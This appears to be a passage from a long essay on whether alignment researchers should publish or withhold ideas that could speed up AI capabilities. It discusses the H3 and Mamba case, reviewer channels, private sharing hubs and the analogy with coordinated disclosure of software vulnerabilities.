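Nate Soares, who led MIRI and whose post had warned that successful interpretability research may become dangerous, took a position between these in 2023. He wanted more of this research, but he encouraged researchers to stop publishing once they understood AI systems well enough to advance capabilities significantly. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share everything freely with one another and commit not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

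The proposal depends on timing. Soares guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights of that kind, and that secrecy would hold back a field that needed to grow. But he expected that if the field became good enough to matter strategically, it would stumble on serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, so it would need to become private before those improvements came. He thought keeping direct capabilities research private was more urgent than restricting interpretability, and he left the final decision to the researchers.

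Bushnaq agreed that the field should prepare early. Organisations had no established way to share sensitive work, and he suggested starting with agreements based on honour, with no legal force. Payor thought people already overestimated what they gained by publishing beyond their close colleagues.

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post pointed out that Anthropic published more interpretability research than anyone else at the time but had made no commitment to stay out of capabilities work. If a network required that commitment, it would exclude some of the field's most productive people, but without the requirement it would lose the safeguard Soares wanted. The network would also have to decide who else was trustworthy, which is itself disputed.

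### The Hungry Hungry Hippos case

The induction-heads finding shows how hard the comparison is, because people have revised their view of its effects more than once. Under Hobbhahn and Chan's classification, it belonged with the riskier work because it was a general insight into how transformers learn from context. Fu and colleagues used it to design H3 in December 2022 and, after small experiments, scaled the design up to hybrid models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, with mostly H3 layers and a few attention layers. These models had lower prediction error than transformers of the same size, did better on most tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and generated text 2.4 times as fast.

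Concern on Twitter about H3 helped to prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (September 2023) presented H3 as the first real example of a danger that had until then seemed theoretical. It also pointed to Hyena, a later design based on H3, whose developers thanked interpretability researchers for inspiration. The post forecast that neither paper would bring powerful AI much closer and that such an architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. It warned more generally that understanding AI systems better also leads to more capable ones. It called this a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but said that keeping research private would have such serious drawbacks that the right choice was unclear.

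Chan replied that H3 should not change many minds in either direction. Researchers had previously credited interpretability with capability advances, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had held up at larger scale or contributed to the best models. He added that each case is therefore weak evidence about the overall risk, but that a single lasting advance could matter a great deal.

Another commenter objected that interpretability had led to just as few improvements in alignment. The commenter knew of one alignment method that came from it, which steers a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Many more papers, the commenter said, had used interpretability to improve capabilities. Chan thought this was an unfair way to judge research that aims at general understanding and does not yet try to solve particular safety problems.

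Three months after the case study, Gu and Dao (2023) took the design further in *Mamba*. Mamba's basic block came partly from H3, which Dao had also worked on. Earlier state space models updated their memory by the same rule at every word. In Mamba, the rule depends on the current word, so the model can store some words and ignore others. Gu and Dao motivated this change with two artificial tasks. In one, a model had to copy scattered items and skip the filler between them. The other was the induction-heads task, on which Mamba kept working for sequences of more than a million tokens. A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

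In March 2024 Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability could concretely help capabilities. He was now much less confident in his earlier argument that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models. He still gave interpretability little of the credit, because researchers had studied models on toy tasks long before and Gu and Dao did not use the measurements that Olsson and colleagues had devised. Another reader agreed that state space models could have made the same progress without interpretability.

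By 2026 the forecast that the architecture would fade looked wrong, at least for open models. *CLASP* (2026), a paper on attacks against these models, describes industrial-scale hybrids such as Jamba and Nemotron as matching or beating pure transformers on standard benchmarks at considerably lower cost, although hybrids had historically been weaker at deep reasoning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), released that June, combines a successor of Mamba with attention layers and has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. In NVIDIA's tests, it generated text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three leading open models, with similar overall accuracy. One of the three, Kimi K2.6, scored 67.2 against its 56.4 on a test of work in a computer terminal.

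The hybrid design may not account for all of that speed, because NVIDIA ran its own model on different software from the others. These models also keep some attention layers to retrieve exact details from earlier in a text. It is not publicly known whether the closed frontier labs use such hybrids.

The warning was right that an interpretability finding could help shape an architecture that developers would use at very large scale about four years later. Chan was probably right that the finding was a small part of the cause, since it supplied a test task for a type of model that already existed. Withholding it might have delayed the hybrids by a few months or not at all. Nobody has published an estimate of that delay, or of how much the finding sped up safety research, so it is not possible to tell from this case whether publication did net good. Judging the harm within a year or two can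 be premature, since anyone who did so in September 2023 would have underestimated it.

The number of such cases also depends on what qualifies as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford web page, credits sustained study of attention mechanisms with numerous fundamental improvements to models. Much of that study was informal and mixed with trial and error. If it counts, interpretability has helped developers far more often than Chan's remarks suggest. But alignment researchers did not do most of that work and could not have kept it private.

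### What silence costs

The essay that a forum member linked to in December 2023 made the broadest case against secrecy. It argued that most scientific progress comes from many people building on each other's results, and that a small trusted group would supply only a minority of the insights alignment needs and would spend its time judging other people's secrets. If only the machine-learning experts of 2012 had been allowed to see later advances, the essay argued, almost everyone who has contributed since could never have entered the field. Alignment already has fewer people than capabilities research and slower feedback from experiments, and secrecy would make both disadvantages worse.

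Some commenters objected that fields begin when a few people find the central idea, and that many others then work out its consequences. One gave the example of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory largely alone in the 1940s. Another replied that Ralph Hartley had published on the subject in 1928, and that someone else would soon have reached Shannon's practical results. The disagreement matters for publication because secrecy does much less harm if progress in alignment depends on one central idea than if it depends on the gradual work of hundreds of people.

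Publishing alignment research openly also helps the field recruit. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne pointed out that his colleagues would publish something anyway, and that most of what they published was capabilities work. Persuading them to study interpretability would be an improvement even if developers could use some of the results. Academics will rarely join a field whose papers they cannot read or cite, and newcomers who are not allowed to publish have few ways to show what they can do.

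Secrecy can change how people think as well as what they post. Gao worried that researchers who are afraid to discuss capabilities become afraid to think about them, even though understanding how leading researchers expect to build powerful AI is valuable for alignment. Mistakes about secrecy are also hard to notice, because someone who withholds a harmless idea never finds out that it was harmless and can go on misjudging ideas for years.

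Ceasing to publish can even reveal that a subject is important. In 1940 American and British physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that papers on the subject had stopped appearing and cited their absence in a letter urging Stalin to start a bomb project. A few alignment researchers who stop posting are much less noticeable, but an organisation that suddenly stops publishing on a line of work might attract similar attention.

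A commenter on Leake's post tried to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of secrecy, assuming ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, all equally able. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by only about 10 per cent. The commenter argued that if secrecy slowed safety research by half, it would do far more harm than it could prevent.

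In the earlier example, dangerous systems are due in 120 months and adequate safety methods in 126. If, at the extreme, published safety research helps developers as much as if its authors worked for them, complete secrecy would reduce the developers' effective workforce from 11 to 10 and delay dangerous systems to month 132 (120 × 1.1). The shortfall would still be six months if safety methods arrived in month 138, so slowing safety research by 8.7 per cent (1 − 126/138) would cancel the benefit of secrecy. If safety research gives developers only a tenth as much help, dangerous systems would arrive after 121.2 months, and a slowdown of 0.9 per cent would cancel the benefit.

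Those figures apply to secrecy across a whole field, and a single result can be far from the average. One reply to the commenter cited training on human preferences, a technique from safety research that helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a widely useful product. The commenter doubted that example and thought safety researchers had advanced capabilities mainly by working on them directly.

The same imbalance in numbers has also been used to argue for secrecy. One reader of the case study reasoned that developers will get more from any finding because more people are available to turn it into a capability, and because capabilities are the easier problem. Another answered that a problem may be easy because it has many solutions, so one more adds little, while a single workable approach to a hard problem may be very valuable. Which of them is right depends on the finding. If it gives developers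 another way to do what they can already do, the imbalance is a reason to publish. If it removes an obstacle holding up thousands of developers, the imbalance is a reason to show it first to the few people who could use it for safety.

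## Asking trusted people before posting

Researchers who cannot decide whether to post an idea can show it in confidence to someone better placed to judge. Kosoy asked in 2020 which channels they should use for this, and alignment researchers still have no agreed procedure. Asking for such a review involves deciding what to ask, choosing a reviewer, agreeing on confidentiality, describing the kind of idea before its details, setting a date for the answer, and deciding in advance what to do if none comes.

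### Krueger's seven options

Karl Krueger, a member of LessWrong, faced this decision in public. Krueger had an idea for getting current AI systems to interact with the world in a more humanlike way without a new architecture, and held it back in case it advanced capabilities. Krueger also doubted that it was new, and expected anyone in the field to reply that they had tried it and nothing interesting had happened. The post offered seven options:

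1. post the idea publicly
2. tell a friend who is closer to AI research
3. send MIRI an alarmed email
4. ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and do whatever it advises
5. spend a week or more working out how to test the idea
6. do nothing and forget it
7. something else

One member replied that testing the idea was the best answer but a lot to ask for something so speculative. If Krueger had no time for it, the member suggested leaving the post up without the idea and seeing whether any trustworthy AI scientist sent a private message. If nobody did, Krueger should forget the idea. The member also thought it reasonable to tell a friend who would keep quiet about anything dangerous, but expected the friend to help less than Krueger hoped, because nobody knows the whole field and an unfamiliar idea is harder to explain than it seems.

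Another member defended doing nothing, writing that people who quietly drop a dangerous idea never learn whether they prevented anything, while whoever breaks the silence gets money and praise. The member guessed that perhaps 30 people in the 1980s had noticed the same trick with nuclear or biological weapons and all kept silent, though nobody could check the number.

Krueger told a friend the idea and then dropped it. Krueger reported this in one line, without the friend's opinion, so readers could not tell whether the idea was any good.

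A researcher who follows the advice to test first will, if the test succeeds, have a more dangerous secret and still nobody to ask. Researchers can avoid this with little extra effort by searching the literature, then asking someone, and testing only if that reviewer sees a reason to.

### Deciding what to ask

Whether an idea is an infohazard depends on the audience, so one alignment researcher preferred to ask what exactly to say, to whom, and in what context. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on long-term risks, summarised advice to consider separately how large an effect the information could have and how many other people already have it or soon will. One reviewer may not be enough, because a person who follows current engineering practice can judge how many people have the information or soon will, while someone who works on alignment is better placed to say whether safety researchers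 could use the idea.

A researcher can sometimes get useful advice without describing the idea. AIWI's *Third Opinion* service lets employees of AI companies put questions to outside experts anonymously. AIWI gives the example of an invented employee, Tom, who has noticed that his company does not publish its safety tests. Tom wants to ask, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" The staff help him ask instead which considerations should decide whether a lab publishes them and what leading labs have done before. The experts can answer without learning which company he works for.

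A researcher with a new optimiser could similarly ask how large a gain would stop the reviewer from publishing one. This discloses almost nothing, but the researcher then has to apply the general answer alone, and the reviewer cannot point out flaws or dangers in an idea they have not seen.

### Choosing a reviewer

A good reviewer knows what developers currently do, can keep a secret, has no reason to exploit the idea and has time to answer. Few people meet all four conditions. Krueger's friend was probably discreet and available, but the thread doesn't show how well they knew the field. A famous alignment researcher may know more but get too many messages to reply.

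Organisations can act as intermediaries. In another LessWrong thread, a member wanted MIRI to provide a form for people who believe they have advanced AI. Someone else doubted that MIRI would do much with such ideas, since it did not do capabilities research. The reply was that MIRI could pass them to capabilities researchers it trusted, and that a stranger could more easily identify a known organisation as responsible than an individual.

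Each extra reviewer improves the advice but adds a chance of a leak. If each reviewer has a 2 per cent chance of letting the idea out, the chance that at least one does so is 5.9 per cent with three reviewers (1 − 0.98³) and 18 per cent with ten. In the earlier table, posting the tested training speed-up would bring a lab forward by an expected 18 hours. If a leak does as much harm as a post, asking three people would bring the lab forward by about one hour in expectation. The 2 per cent is an assumption, but the leak risk would have to be very high for asking a few people to do as much harm as posting.

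### When the best judges work at frontier labs

Most people who know whether an idea is new to frontier labs work at one, and so do many safety researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI companies increasingly do the safety work that universities might once have done. A reviewer who cares about safety may therefore work for a company that would profit from the idea.

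Such a reviewer also cannot say everything they know. In May 2026, Daniel Tan suggested in *Writing* that labs have probably accumulated alignment findings they can never publish because the findings are too close to secrets about how they train models. An employee who told an outsider "we already do this" would give away one of those secrets.

The employee can still advise for or against posting. "Go ahead" might mean that the lab already uses the idea or that it tried the idea and failed, and the researcher does not need to know which. "Keep it quiet" is harder to interpret, because the employee may think the idea is dangerous or may prefer that rival labs not see it. In the second case, the researcher has given one lab a head start, which could be worse than giving every lab the idea at once if that lab is the least careful.

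A researcher can avoid this by asking the lab employee only a general question, such as whether people still work on a given problem, and sharing the details with someone outside the labs, who will know less about current practice. Former lab employees have some of both advantages, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly and their old contracts may restrict what they can say.

### Confidentiality first, details later

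A reviewer should agree to the conditions before hearing the idea, because the researcher has no leverage afterwards. The agreement should settle whom the reviewer may tell and whether they may use the idea in their own work. AIWI requires its experts to accept its terms before they receive a question. They may not disclose the question, the discussion or the fact that the question came through the service. They may let what they learn inform their own research. AIWI says it could not realistically forbid this, since the right expert has probably already been working on something similar.

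That permission does little harm when the question is whether a company is behaving badly. It would defeat the purpose for a capabilities insight, because the main danger is that the reviewer will use the idea. Researchers therefore need a narrower promise from reviewers, such as not to use the idea to make models more capable. Some experts will refuse, because they cannot unlearn what they hear and may later have trouble proving that their own work is independent. Without an explicit promise, the researcher and the reviewer may disagree about whether the reviewer must defer to the researcher's view of the danger. The section on who should decide covers this dispute.

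The researcher can then describe the idea in stages. Someone with a new way of choosing training text might first say only that the result concerns training data and ask whether the reviewer will hear it in confidence. If the reviewer agrees, the researcher can add how large the gain was and at what scale, and explain the method only if the reviewer needs it. Krueger's post was a public version of the first stage. It named the subject, and the advice to wait for private messages relied on the right people responding, though someone eager to exploit the idea could also have written.

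In one example from biosecurity, the user more better asked on the Effective Altruism Forum about handling sensitive questions, and someone on the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, offered a contact form. The staff member asked people to leave sensitive details out of the form and to arrange a safer follow-up, such as a phone call, if they needed one. Another forum user thought that talking to an experienced person was much better than writing up the concern, but said this does not scale well.

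Staging works badly when the general idea is most of the secret, as with Bostrom's idea hazards. A reviewer who hears that a small change halves training costs may start looking for it, even without the details. However, a reviewer who knows only the subject can give little specific advice.

### Setting a date and interpreting silence

Reviewers are usually doing the researcher a favour, so reviews are easily delayed. An organiser of AI safety research programmes once read a draft with an alarming argument about AI and could not dismiss it, but kept putting it aside until a mutual contact encouraged them to start summarising it. Setting a deadline makes a reviewer more likely to answer or decline. The deadline is mainly there so the researcher knows when to stop waiting, whereas deadlines in computer security put pressure on the maker of a product.

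A few weeks is a realistic deadline for a reply. AIWI tells users that its experts can take several weeks to answer, even with staff following up. A shorter deadline encourages reviewers to answer hastily, without reading the whole message.

A reviewer who doesn't reply may be busy, may have found the idea too dull to answer, or may think it dangerous and not want to discuss it by email. Researchers should therefore decide in advance what to do if nobody replies, depending on the idea. Posting is reasonable if the idea is untested and shows none of the usual signs of danger, but a researcher who has already measured a solid gain should ask someone else. Krueger's adviser recommended forgetting the idea if nobody replied, which is safe but may lose one that would have helped alignment.

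### What asking a chatbot discloses

A chatbot answers at once and has been trained on much of the published literature, so it can often find earlier work that shows an idea is not new. It can't show an outsider what labs try in secret. Krueger's fourth option also sends the idea to a frontier lab's servers, and what happens to it there depends on the lab's terms and the user's settings.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use chats from its consumer plans to improve its models if the user allows it. Even without that permission, it may analyse conversations flagged for safety review and use them to train models for its safeguards team. It does not use incognito chats to improve Claude. Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button sends Anthropic the whole conversation, which it separates from the user's identity and may keep for up to five years.

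Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* sets the ordinary retention period at five years for users who allow training and 30 days for those who do not. Anthropic will not use deleted conversations for future training. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July 2026 version still let users control whether their conversations helped improve its models. A newer version took effect on 10 September, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, which tracks changes to the policy, lists mainly new provisions for residents of Korea.

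Business customers have separate terms. From June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required the company to keep prompts to its most capable models for 30 days. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic dropped the requirement for two of those models in September after business customers objected.

If training is switched off, the main exposure from a chat is a temporary copy that somebody at Anthropic would have to find, read and act on, so a chat is much less risky than a public post. Allowing training is riskier because the idea could influence models the lab uses for its own research, though one conversation among so many will probably have no noticeable effect. A model running on the researcher's own computer avoids both risks. AIWI recommends one to its users for refining a question and disguising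 their writing style.

### A shared repository that nobody wanted to run

Individual requests for advice depend on whom the researcher knows. In September 2022, an alignment researcher who writes as porby proposed a shared system in *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* and described three hypothetical cases it should handle.

- An independent researcher finds a trick that makes models generalise much faster. It scores well on tests of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, but it also lets a small model trained on a workstation beat a leading model of the time at predicting text. The researcher thinks somebody in safety should know, and has no trusted contacts.
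- Another independent researcher wants to start an alignment project that uses capability results from an obscure, already public subfield. Asking in public whether anyone else is working on the topic would draw developers' attention to it.
- An employee of a large technology company learns of an internal result that matters for alignment. The company will not pursue it because it does not increase capability, and will not release it because it might reveal future products. The employee gives up.

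In porby's proposal, an independent hub would hold anything that was not obviously safe to publish. Anyone could submit a question, paper, dataset or code and set a minimum level of access for it. Readers would need explicit approval, and only a handful of people would see the most sensitive entries. Contracts would back up the technical protection. Since most contributors could not search the hub, some readers would have to watch for new material and tell contributors about related work or offer guidance.

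Simply ranking readers by level of access would not work, because companies would not want competitors' staff to see their entries. Employers might also regard anyone with reading rights as legally tainted and keep them away from capabilities work, which would discourage lab employees from joining. For security, porby wanted sensible basics but no defence against kidnappers, arguing that anyone after capabilities secrets could far more easily hire a senior person from a capabilities lab.

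A hub where researchers can safely submit risky work might encourage more of it. porby answered that the hub would mostly encourage researchers who were already worried about publishing, and that fear of touching capabilities might be keeping them from important alignment results. That is plausible only if the hub keeps submissions secret, and a single leak could expose work that would not otherwise have existed.

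porby then asked about a dozen people in the field. Their general reaction was that the system might be useful if it took off, but it did not solve a problem that any of them had. Nobody was enthusiastic about coordinating between contributors and readers. Running the hub would have meant paying trusted, well-informed people to do that instead of research, which porby thought questionable. porby also expected staff of large organisations to submit only what they would have published anyway. The gap in coordination was real, porby concluded, but this proposal did not fill it well.

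The poll was small, and porby could probably reach established researchers more easily than the isolated newcomers in the first two cases. The poll is therefore better evidence about the supply of organisers than about demand. The shortage of organisers was enough to stop the project.

### Leventov's single workspace

Roman Leventov objected that porby had asked the wrong question, arguing that whether the field as a whole could coordinate mattered more than whether the system solved any one researcher's problem. In January 2023 he proposed something simpler. An AI safety lab, or preferably several together, would give outside researchers access to a private workspace much like a company's internal chat and document store. Members would sign agreements covering confidentiality, competition and publication, but would have no salary or manager. Everyone inside could see everything, so nobody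 would need to grade entries or match readers to them.

Leventov thought the members would mostly be independent researchers, because academics and doctoral students need to publish. He worried that there were too few independent researchers, that they were sometimes less involved or less able, and that the extra risk of leaks might cancel out the value of their work. He thought a consortium would reduce both problems and let labs compare their rules for handling infohazards.

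porby agreed that this was much more practical, because it did not place the same burden on coordinators. Leventov was confident that people would use it, since three people had cared enough to write posts about the problem and another researcher had told him privately of the same frustration. That is little evidence, and it does not show that any lab would pay for the legal and technical work.

### Documents, messages and mentoring programmes

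In practice, people relied on personal contacts. porby described researchers passing around online documents, a method that was hard to expand safely. The blog post *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* describes its writer sending unlisted posts to a few people by direct message. Anyone who receives the link to an unlisted post can open it. The writer could send posts only to people who were trustworthy and would not mind regular messages about new drafts. The writer wanted a website that would let authors choose who could read each post, and pointed out that someone trusted to write for a group may not be trusted to read everything its members can.

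Newcomers have fewer such contacts. One who had just received a grant asked porby for directions. The newcomer suggested recording their work in a private chat channel that a mentor could read when convenient, but did not know whom to invite. porby said that public questions were fine for safe or well-known material, and had abandoned a few lines of research that were neither. For other material, porby advised writing politely to people in the field and letting them decide whether to answer. porby also recommended mentoring programmes such as Refine, AI Safety Camp and MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers.

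A mentor already knows the project, so a scholar can raise a doubtful result without explaining the background. But the mentor's opinion may affect the scholar's career. MATS introduced separate support staff in its winter 2022–23 programme, partly so that scholars could discuss problems they would not take to their mentor. In 2025, MATS based its decisions about extending a scholar's research largely on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the scholar's research plan. The review is fair to the scholar, but it sends the plan to people the scholar did not choose, so it is unsuitable for secret ideas.

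These programmes were designed to train researchers, and they reach only the people they admit. Somebody like Krueger, with a single idea and no plan to enter the field, would have little reason to apply. Some MATS alumni have gone on to work at Anthropic, so a scholar who confides in a fellow scholar may be confiding in a future lab employee.

### The nearest thing to a standing channel in 2026

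There is still no well-known office that reviews outsiders' ideas for capabilities risk. The closest is Third Opinion, which the nonprofit OAISIS (2024), now operating as AIWI, launched in December 2024. It was still running in July 2026, when AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* presented it as the first stage of AIWI's help for possible whistleblowers. Third Opinion runs on GlobaLeaks, open-source software for anonymous submissions that a commenter had suggested to porby in 2022 as a basis for the repository.

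An employee submits a question through the Tor network, which hides the sender's location, then logs back in to refine it with AIWI's staff. The employee and staff choose experts with no meaningful connection to the employee's company. AIWI passes answers and follow-up questions between the employee and the experts, and deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity. Unlike the poll that ended porby's project, this arrangement does not depend on having volunteers in advance, because AIWI recruits experts for each question.

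The service is for people who suspect their own organisation may be acting against the public interest. Its topics include publication practices and research that could be misused, so a lab employee uneasy about a planned paper could ask for advice. An outsider with a new training method would not fit. The experts may also draw on the questions they receive in their own research.

It also cannot help the employee in porby's third case, who wants safety researchers elsewhere to have a result that the company will not release. AIWI tells users to leave confidential information out of their questions, and the result itself is confidential.

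## Borrowing the disclosure procedure used for software flaws

Security researchers regularly find flaws that would be dangerous to publish immediately, such as one in a phone's image software that might let an attacker take over the phone by sending a picture. They handle these through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker privately and publishes the details after the maker repairs the flaw or a deadline passes. Some people have proposed the same procedure for dangerous ideas, but it relies on somebody being able to repair the flaw, which is hard to arrange for an insight that advances AI capabilities.

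### From private report to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps finders and makers deal with one another. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* describes the stages of a typical case:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker.
2. The maker confirms that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
3. The maker writes and tests a fix, and the finder may check that it works.
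4. The finder, the maker or both publish a description of the flaw and the fix.
5. Users install the fix.

The deadline starts when the finder reports the flaw to the maker. If the maker has no fix by then, the finder usually publishes anyway. Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, adopted this rule. Its researchers had previously let makers choose the date for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes in that period took over six months and that some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline on 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a fix. Google had extended the deadline in ten cases. It gave 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in computer processors.

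The team insists on a deadline because attackers often find the same flaws. It also thinks publishing an unfixed flaw rarely helps attackers much, because a report usually covers only one of several flaws that an attack needs, and anyone able to build the rest of the attack could probably find a substitute for that flaw.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* set different deadlines. Anthropic's policy covers flaws that it finds in other people's software.

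| Organisation | Usual deadline | If attackers already use the flaw | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a fix | May publish sooner | Longer for hard changes, such as a change to a standard |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | 14 days if a fix is imminent, or 3 if attackers already use the flaw |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 7 days | 14 days if the maker is making progress, or 7 if attackers already use the flaw |

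Project Zero and Anthropic generally wait 30 days after a fix appears before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it. If a maker releases a fix on day 47, Project Zero publishes on day 77.

Anthropic's deadline for reports made before 2027 is 90 days. AI has made long deadlines harder to defend, because more people now find the same flaw at about the same time. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* gives the example of Himanshu Anand, a security analyst who in April 2026 reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing. He learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, Linux distributors agreed to keep a flaw quiet for five days while they prepared fixes, but others who had found the same type of flaw published it within hours. Ideas about AI will probably also stay secret for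 less time as models help more people reach them.

If a maker does not answer, or a flaw affects many companies, the finder can ask a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC checks the report and, if it takes the case, contacts the maker, sets a disclosure date and warns other companies that use the product. It may refuse a case because the flaw is minor or its staff lack time. Anyone who submits a report accepts that CERT/CC makes the final decisions about its own handling of the case and its own notice, but the finder still owns the information and may publish it at any time. Nobody wanted to do this kind of coordinating for porby's repository.

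### MadHatter's proposal

On 23 November 2023 the LessWrong member MadHatter proposed this kind of procedure for dangerous ideas in general. In *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, MadHatter (2023) argued that people cannot keep shared secrets for long, that nothing can be extremely dangerous once everyone knows how it works, and that a secret known to a few people mainly gives those few an advantage. MadHatter concluded that anyone who knows an infohazard, and suspects that somebody else knows it too, has a duty to publish it after "some sort of responsible disclosure process with your local government".

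Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, asked MadHatter to apply this to an expert who discovers an easy way to make a deadly new pandemic virus with widely available equipment. MadHatter would tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, and wait for permission to publish. If the agency refused to discuss the discovery seriously, MadHatter would take 90 days as a starting point, because that was the standard for software flaws. If the agency did engage, MadHatter would wait as long as it asked, unless it seemed to be stalling to gain an unfair advantage.

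Byrnes thought the CDC would reply that it had worked on pandemic defence for decades, would not finish soon, and could do little except delay the spread of the recipe. In that case he saw no reason ever to publish, and said the reasonable time limit was "Infinity". MadHatter eventually settled on 90 days plus or minus a few decades, depending on conscience. A limit that can stretch by decades puts no pressure on anyone, so by then their positions differed much less in practice, though they still disagreed in principle.

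MadHatter could not name a recipient for AI disclosures. MadHatter did not know which US agency considered itself responsible for the risks, guessed the National Security Agency (NSA), and said it was extremely unclear what would count as a secure channel to it. The NSA protects American government systems and intercepts foreign communications. MadHatter worried that a government with a lead in language models might use them to manipulate public opinion.

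MadHatter also predicted that human-level AI would arrive within months if everyone released what they knew, and was unsure whether people wanted that. Anyone who thinks safety research needs more time would take this prediction as a reason to keep ideas private.

In a later review of the post, Martin Randall thought that some of its reasoning failed, and sketched a better argument for disclosure. Someone who discovers a dangerous idea cannot judge alone whether anybody could reduce the danger, so they should consult people who might be able to. Randall also assumed that if any idea made catastrophe unavoidable, humanity was already doomed, so the argument only has to consider dangers that somebody can reduce. Byrnes would have reason to reject that assumption, since keeping a recipe secret for decades could give people time to develop a defence. Without the assumption, Randall's argument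 supports consulting somebody but does not show that the idea should eventually become public.

### Why AI research differs from software flaws

Researchers had already made the comparison with software flaws in a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared misuse, and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the usual delay of about a month before disclosing software flaws.

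In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether such arguments apply to AI. In their framework, publication helps attackers if they could use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. It helps defenders if more people then look for a solution, an effective solution exists, and that solution can spread easily.

By these criteria, publishing software flaws usually helps defenders. Software makers can often release a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers often install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been worse, because it would have helped countries build bombs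 without helping anyone survive an attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought many misuses of AI would also be hard to defend against, because AI can imitate people and exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software update cannot stop people from recognising one another by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that carries a risk of misuse would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security. They deliberately left out other benefits of publication, such as faster scientific progress.

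Their argument concerns people who misuse AI on purpose, whereas the main worry about a capabilities insight is that developers will use it as intended and build something they cannot control. The comparison with software flaws is even weaker in this case, for several reasons.

Someone who finds a software flaw knows whom to tell, because the flaw is in a particular product. This doesn't work for a better way of training models, which isn't tied to any product. The companies best placed to use it are the frontier labs, and the researcher is trying to avoid telling them.

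Labs would also gain from being told a secret. A software maker that learns of a flaw has extra work to do, while a lab that learns of a better training method can build a better model. A 90-day private period would therefore give the lab a 90-day head start on its rivals. Google's Project Zero avoids a milder form of this problem by not giving Google early warning of flaws in other companies' software that Google uses.

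Nobody can fix a capabilities insight either, because it is a method that works. The danger would go away only if developers knew how to make the resulting systems safe. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe discussed a simpler case, in which a technology does harm through its own defects and researchers can delay publication until they have repaired it. That is feasible for a text generator that produces offensive language, but nobody knows how long the repair would take for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

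A short delay therefore achieves little. A paper that saves developers two months more than it saves safety researchers does about the same harm if it comes out 90 days later. The delay would help only if a lab found the idea itself during those 90 days, so that publication saved the lab less time, or if safety researchers made good use of the extra time.

### Where the 2020 argument fits less well

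Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for pessimism, the difficulty of changing social habits, matters less for capabilities insights. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a good safety method would need to reach just those companies, whereas a defence against imitated voices would have to reach everyone with a telephone. Spreading a safety method could be relatively easy by the framework's own criteria, if it did not make the models much worse and the companies wanted it.

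Publishing alignment research also brings in people who could help find that method. Under the framework, this is a defensive benefit, which the enrichment example lacks. The framework therefore leaves room for publishing most alignment research, but it does not support the assumption, reasonable in security research, that openness usually favours the defenders.

The paper also advises researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and to disregard the common defense that another group would soon publish the same result. But Shevlane and Dafoe did count the chance that attackers would discover the knowledge for themselves. By that rule, an alignment researcher deciding whether to post an idea may consider that a lab would have found it next month anyway, but not that another forum member would have posted it.

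They also expected publication to help most those who can use an idea but couldn't discover it. A likely example is a developer somewhat behind the frontier, with plenty of computing power but fewer researchers. Estimates that consider only the leading lab would miss that developer's gain.

Evidence from Grover, a generator of fake news articles, supports Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to keep some tests for deception in reserve. Its developers used a detector to filter out the articles that the detector recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them.

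### Flaws in AI models

Some findings about AI concern a system whose developer can act on them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed that outside researchers should be able to report flaws in deployed AI systems, much as they report flaws in software. They called for standard report forms, reporting programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and a way to pass reports to every affected company. Sharing reports matters because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on another company's model.

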